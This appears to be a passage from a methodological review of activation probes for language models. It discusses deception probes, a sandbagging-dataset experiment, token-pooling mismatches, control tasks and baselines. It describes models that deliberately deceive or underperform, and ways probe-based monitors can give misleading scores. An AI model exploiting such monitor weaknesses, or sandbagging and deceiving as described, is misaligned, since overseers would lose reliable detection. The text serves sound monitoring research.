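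A stronger test keeps the instruction the same and varies the behaviour. For example, a researcher could tell the model to lie every time and check whether the probe gives higher scores to successful lies than to failed ones. A probe that detects only the instruction would score both the same.

### Truth and intent at the end of a statement

The end of a response can reveal something other than the intended label. Natarajan and colleagues want their probes to detect an intention to deceive, not whether a sentence is true, so they leave out the last five tokens of each training statement. A statement about blue whales might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears.

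This precaution matters most if the deceptive examples contain more false statements than the honest ones. A probe that reads the final tokens could then learn to detect falsehood, and would miss a model that misleads people with true statements. If each statement appears once with each instruction, truth alone can't predict the label. But the final tokens can still show whether the statement conflicts with the instruction, and the activations for that conflict may differ from those for an intention to deceive.

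Cutting off the end of a reply can remove useful evidence when the label depends on how the reply ends. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, an honest and a sycophantic reply could differ only in the number near the end, so dropping the last five tokens might remove all of the evidence in the text itself.

### Fitting on one token and scoring another

A probe can give misleading results if it is applied to different tokens from those it was trained on. Suppose a direction fitted at the last token scores 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but gives every comma a score of 3. If a researcher then scores each text by its maximum over all tokens, every text with a comma gets a 3. The AUROC among those texts is 0.5, even though the last-token scores still separate them perfectly.

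This kind of mismatch lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Refitting the direction on averaged activations and scoring those averages changed AUROC much less, from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.015 across two concepts and three models.

An experiment from September 2026 shows that the choice of tokens can reverse a conclusion. The researcher ran existing responses from another study's datasets through Llama-3.2-3B and recorded its activations. The researcher trained probes on the role-playing responses and tested them on 912 examples from a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. With activations averaged over the whole response, the AUROC was 0.221, meaning the probe usually ranked honest responses above deceptive ones.

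To test whether the format of the responses was to blame, the researcher replaced each one with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. A second probe, trained and tested on the average of the last four tokens, went through the same comparison:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

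Someone who averaged over the whole response would conclude that the original format was part of the problem, while someone who read the last four tokens would conclude that it helped. The difference between the two changes is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher also chose the four-token window on another model and fixed it before this test.

The experiment doesn't show which difference between the responses caused the reversal. The fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as the formatting, and it always put the answer near the end. The confirmation also covers only one model. Even with the fixed sentence, both probes still ranked the responses worse than chance.

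### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test of whether a probe finds information in the activations or just memorises which label goes with each word. The paper uses part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

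They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. These are their results, in percentage points, for two layers of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

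The neural network probe is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising. The more relevant result for a layer sweep is that the first layer gives slightly higher accuracy, but the second gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read there. A sweep based only on accuracy could therefore favour a layer where memorising is easy.

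*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to using the control task as one. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English. The best possible method is therefore pure memorisation, and the task looks little like natural language. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

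A control task has to match the shortcut a researcher is worried about. When a probe reads many tokens in a text, one possible shortcut is their position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* labels a token in a chain of thought as positive if copying its activation into a prompt for an immediate answer makes the model answer correctly. Copying works more often for tokens early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by estimating a token's position.

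The study's first control gives all tokens at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the label only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other relation between labels and tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second, so position alone explains little of their accuracy.

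On causal judgement questions, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of only 0.524, slightly below its score on the first control. The same controls would be useful for any probe whose labels become more or less common as a text goes on, such as a harm detector trained on replies that tend to turn harmful near the end.

### Baselines from the text and from layer 0

A text-only baseline tests whether a probe adds anything to what a simple classifier can learn from the text alone. It can also reveal problems in the data. In the September 2026 sandbagging experiment, a score based only on which dataset a question came from had an AUROC of 0.946. The researcher didn't establish whether the probes used this information, but found the same reversal within each dataset.

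*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends judging a probe against both a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score achievable from some stated baseline information, and the ceiling is the score achievable from the full input. An AUROC of 0.80 is close to the best possible if the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.82. If the floor is 0.78 and the ceiling is 0.99, the same score means the probe has found very little beyond the baseline.

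A probe at layer 0 provides a baseline without a separate classifier. If the probe reads the same fixed token in every text, its score should be at chance, as it was at the last token of Zhou's prompts. A higher score means the tokens differ. With mean pooling, if the embeddings contain no information about position, a linear probe at layer 0 gives each word a fixed score and averages them, so it measures how well word choice alone predicts the label.

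Comparing layer 0 with a deeper layer can still understate what the deeper layer adds. Suppose a probe on layer 0 is 80% accurate because of word identity, and a probe on layer 12 is also 80% accurate because of context, after the model has discarded some of the word identity. Layer 12 seems to add nothing, even if a probe on both layers together would be 95% accurate.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by training one probe on layer 0 and another on layer 0 joined to layer $l$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is a probe's cross-entropy loss on new data, the information that layer $l$ adds is

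$$\mathcal{L}(x^0) - \mathcal{L}([x^0, x^l])$$

Using this measure, Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested. A researcher looking for where a model stores contextual information can therefore reach a different answer with this measure than with an ordinary layer sweep.

### Matching positions and fixing choices

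The mismatch results suggest that researchers should train and score a probe at the same kind of position with the same pooling. This isn't always possible, because a monitor may need to score unfinished text, and it isn't always necessary. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on mean scores and then used a moving average, which caught nearly all the long attacks but raised many false alarms. When training and scoring differ, researchers should at least choose the threshold and measure the errors with the scoring rule they will use in deployment.

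Choosing layers and tokens before looking at test results also prevents a lucky choice from inflating the score, a problem measured for layer sweeps in an earlier section. A layer chosen in advance can still perform nearly as well as the best one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a preselected layer about 44% of the way up each model. In a later sweep, this layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

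It also helps to publish results for the main alternatives. For example, the full table from the September 2026 experiment is more informative than either row alone.

### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Gilg and colleagues, for example, could still read a model's preferences at layers where copying the activations no longer changed its choices.

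*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a similar split for truthfulness. The researchers added a difference-of-means direction to the activations and measured how far this shifted the model towards true answers. The added vector had the same length relative to the activation at every layer. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 3 12B, with the shift in log-probability.

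| Layer, of 48 | Probe AUROC | Shift towards true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 21 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 24 | 0.971 | 0.381 |
| 27 | 0.964 | 0.046 |
| 36 | 0.953 | 0.030 |

Between layers 21 and 27, AUROC falls by 0.004, while the effect on the model's answers falls by about 92%. The model may have already done most of its processing of this information by layer 27, or the difference of means may be a poor direction for changing the model at that depth. A layer sweep based on AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations, and the two layers would look nearly interchangeable in it.

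The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best direction for changing the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that changed behaviour most was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. A researcher who finds a good probe therefore can't assume that adding its weight vector to the activations is the best way to change the model's behaviour.

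Showing that a model uses something requires an intervention. Zhou found a group of 256 neurons associated with fearful scenes. Setting them to zero reduced the share of fearful scenes the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, while recognition of the other three categories changed by half a point on average. This is stronger evidence that the model relies on those neurons than any probe score would be.

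For a monitor, it may not matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds, because information the model ignores can still predict what it will do. It matters more to someone who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour. They can use a layer sweep to decide where to look first, but they still have to test whether changing the activations there changes the output.
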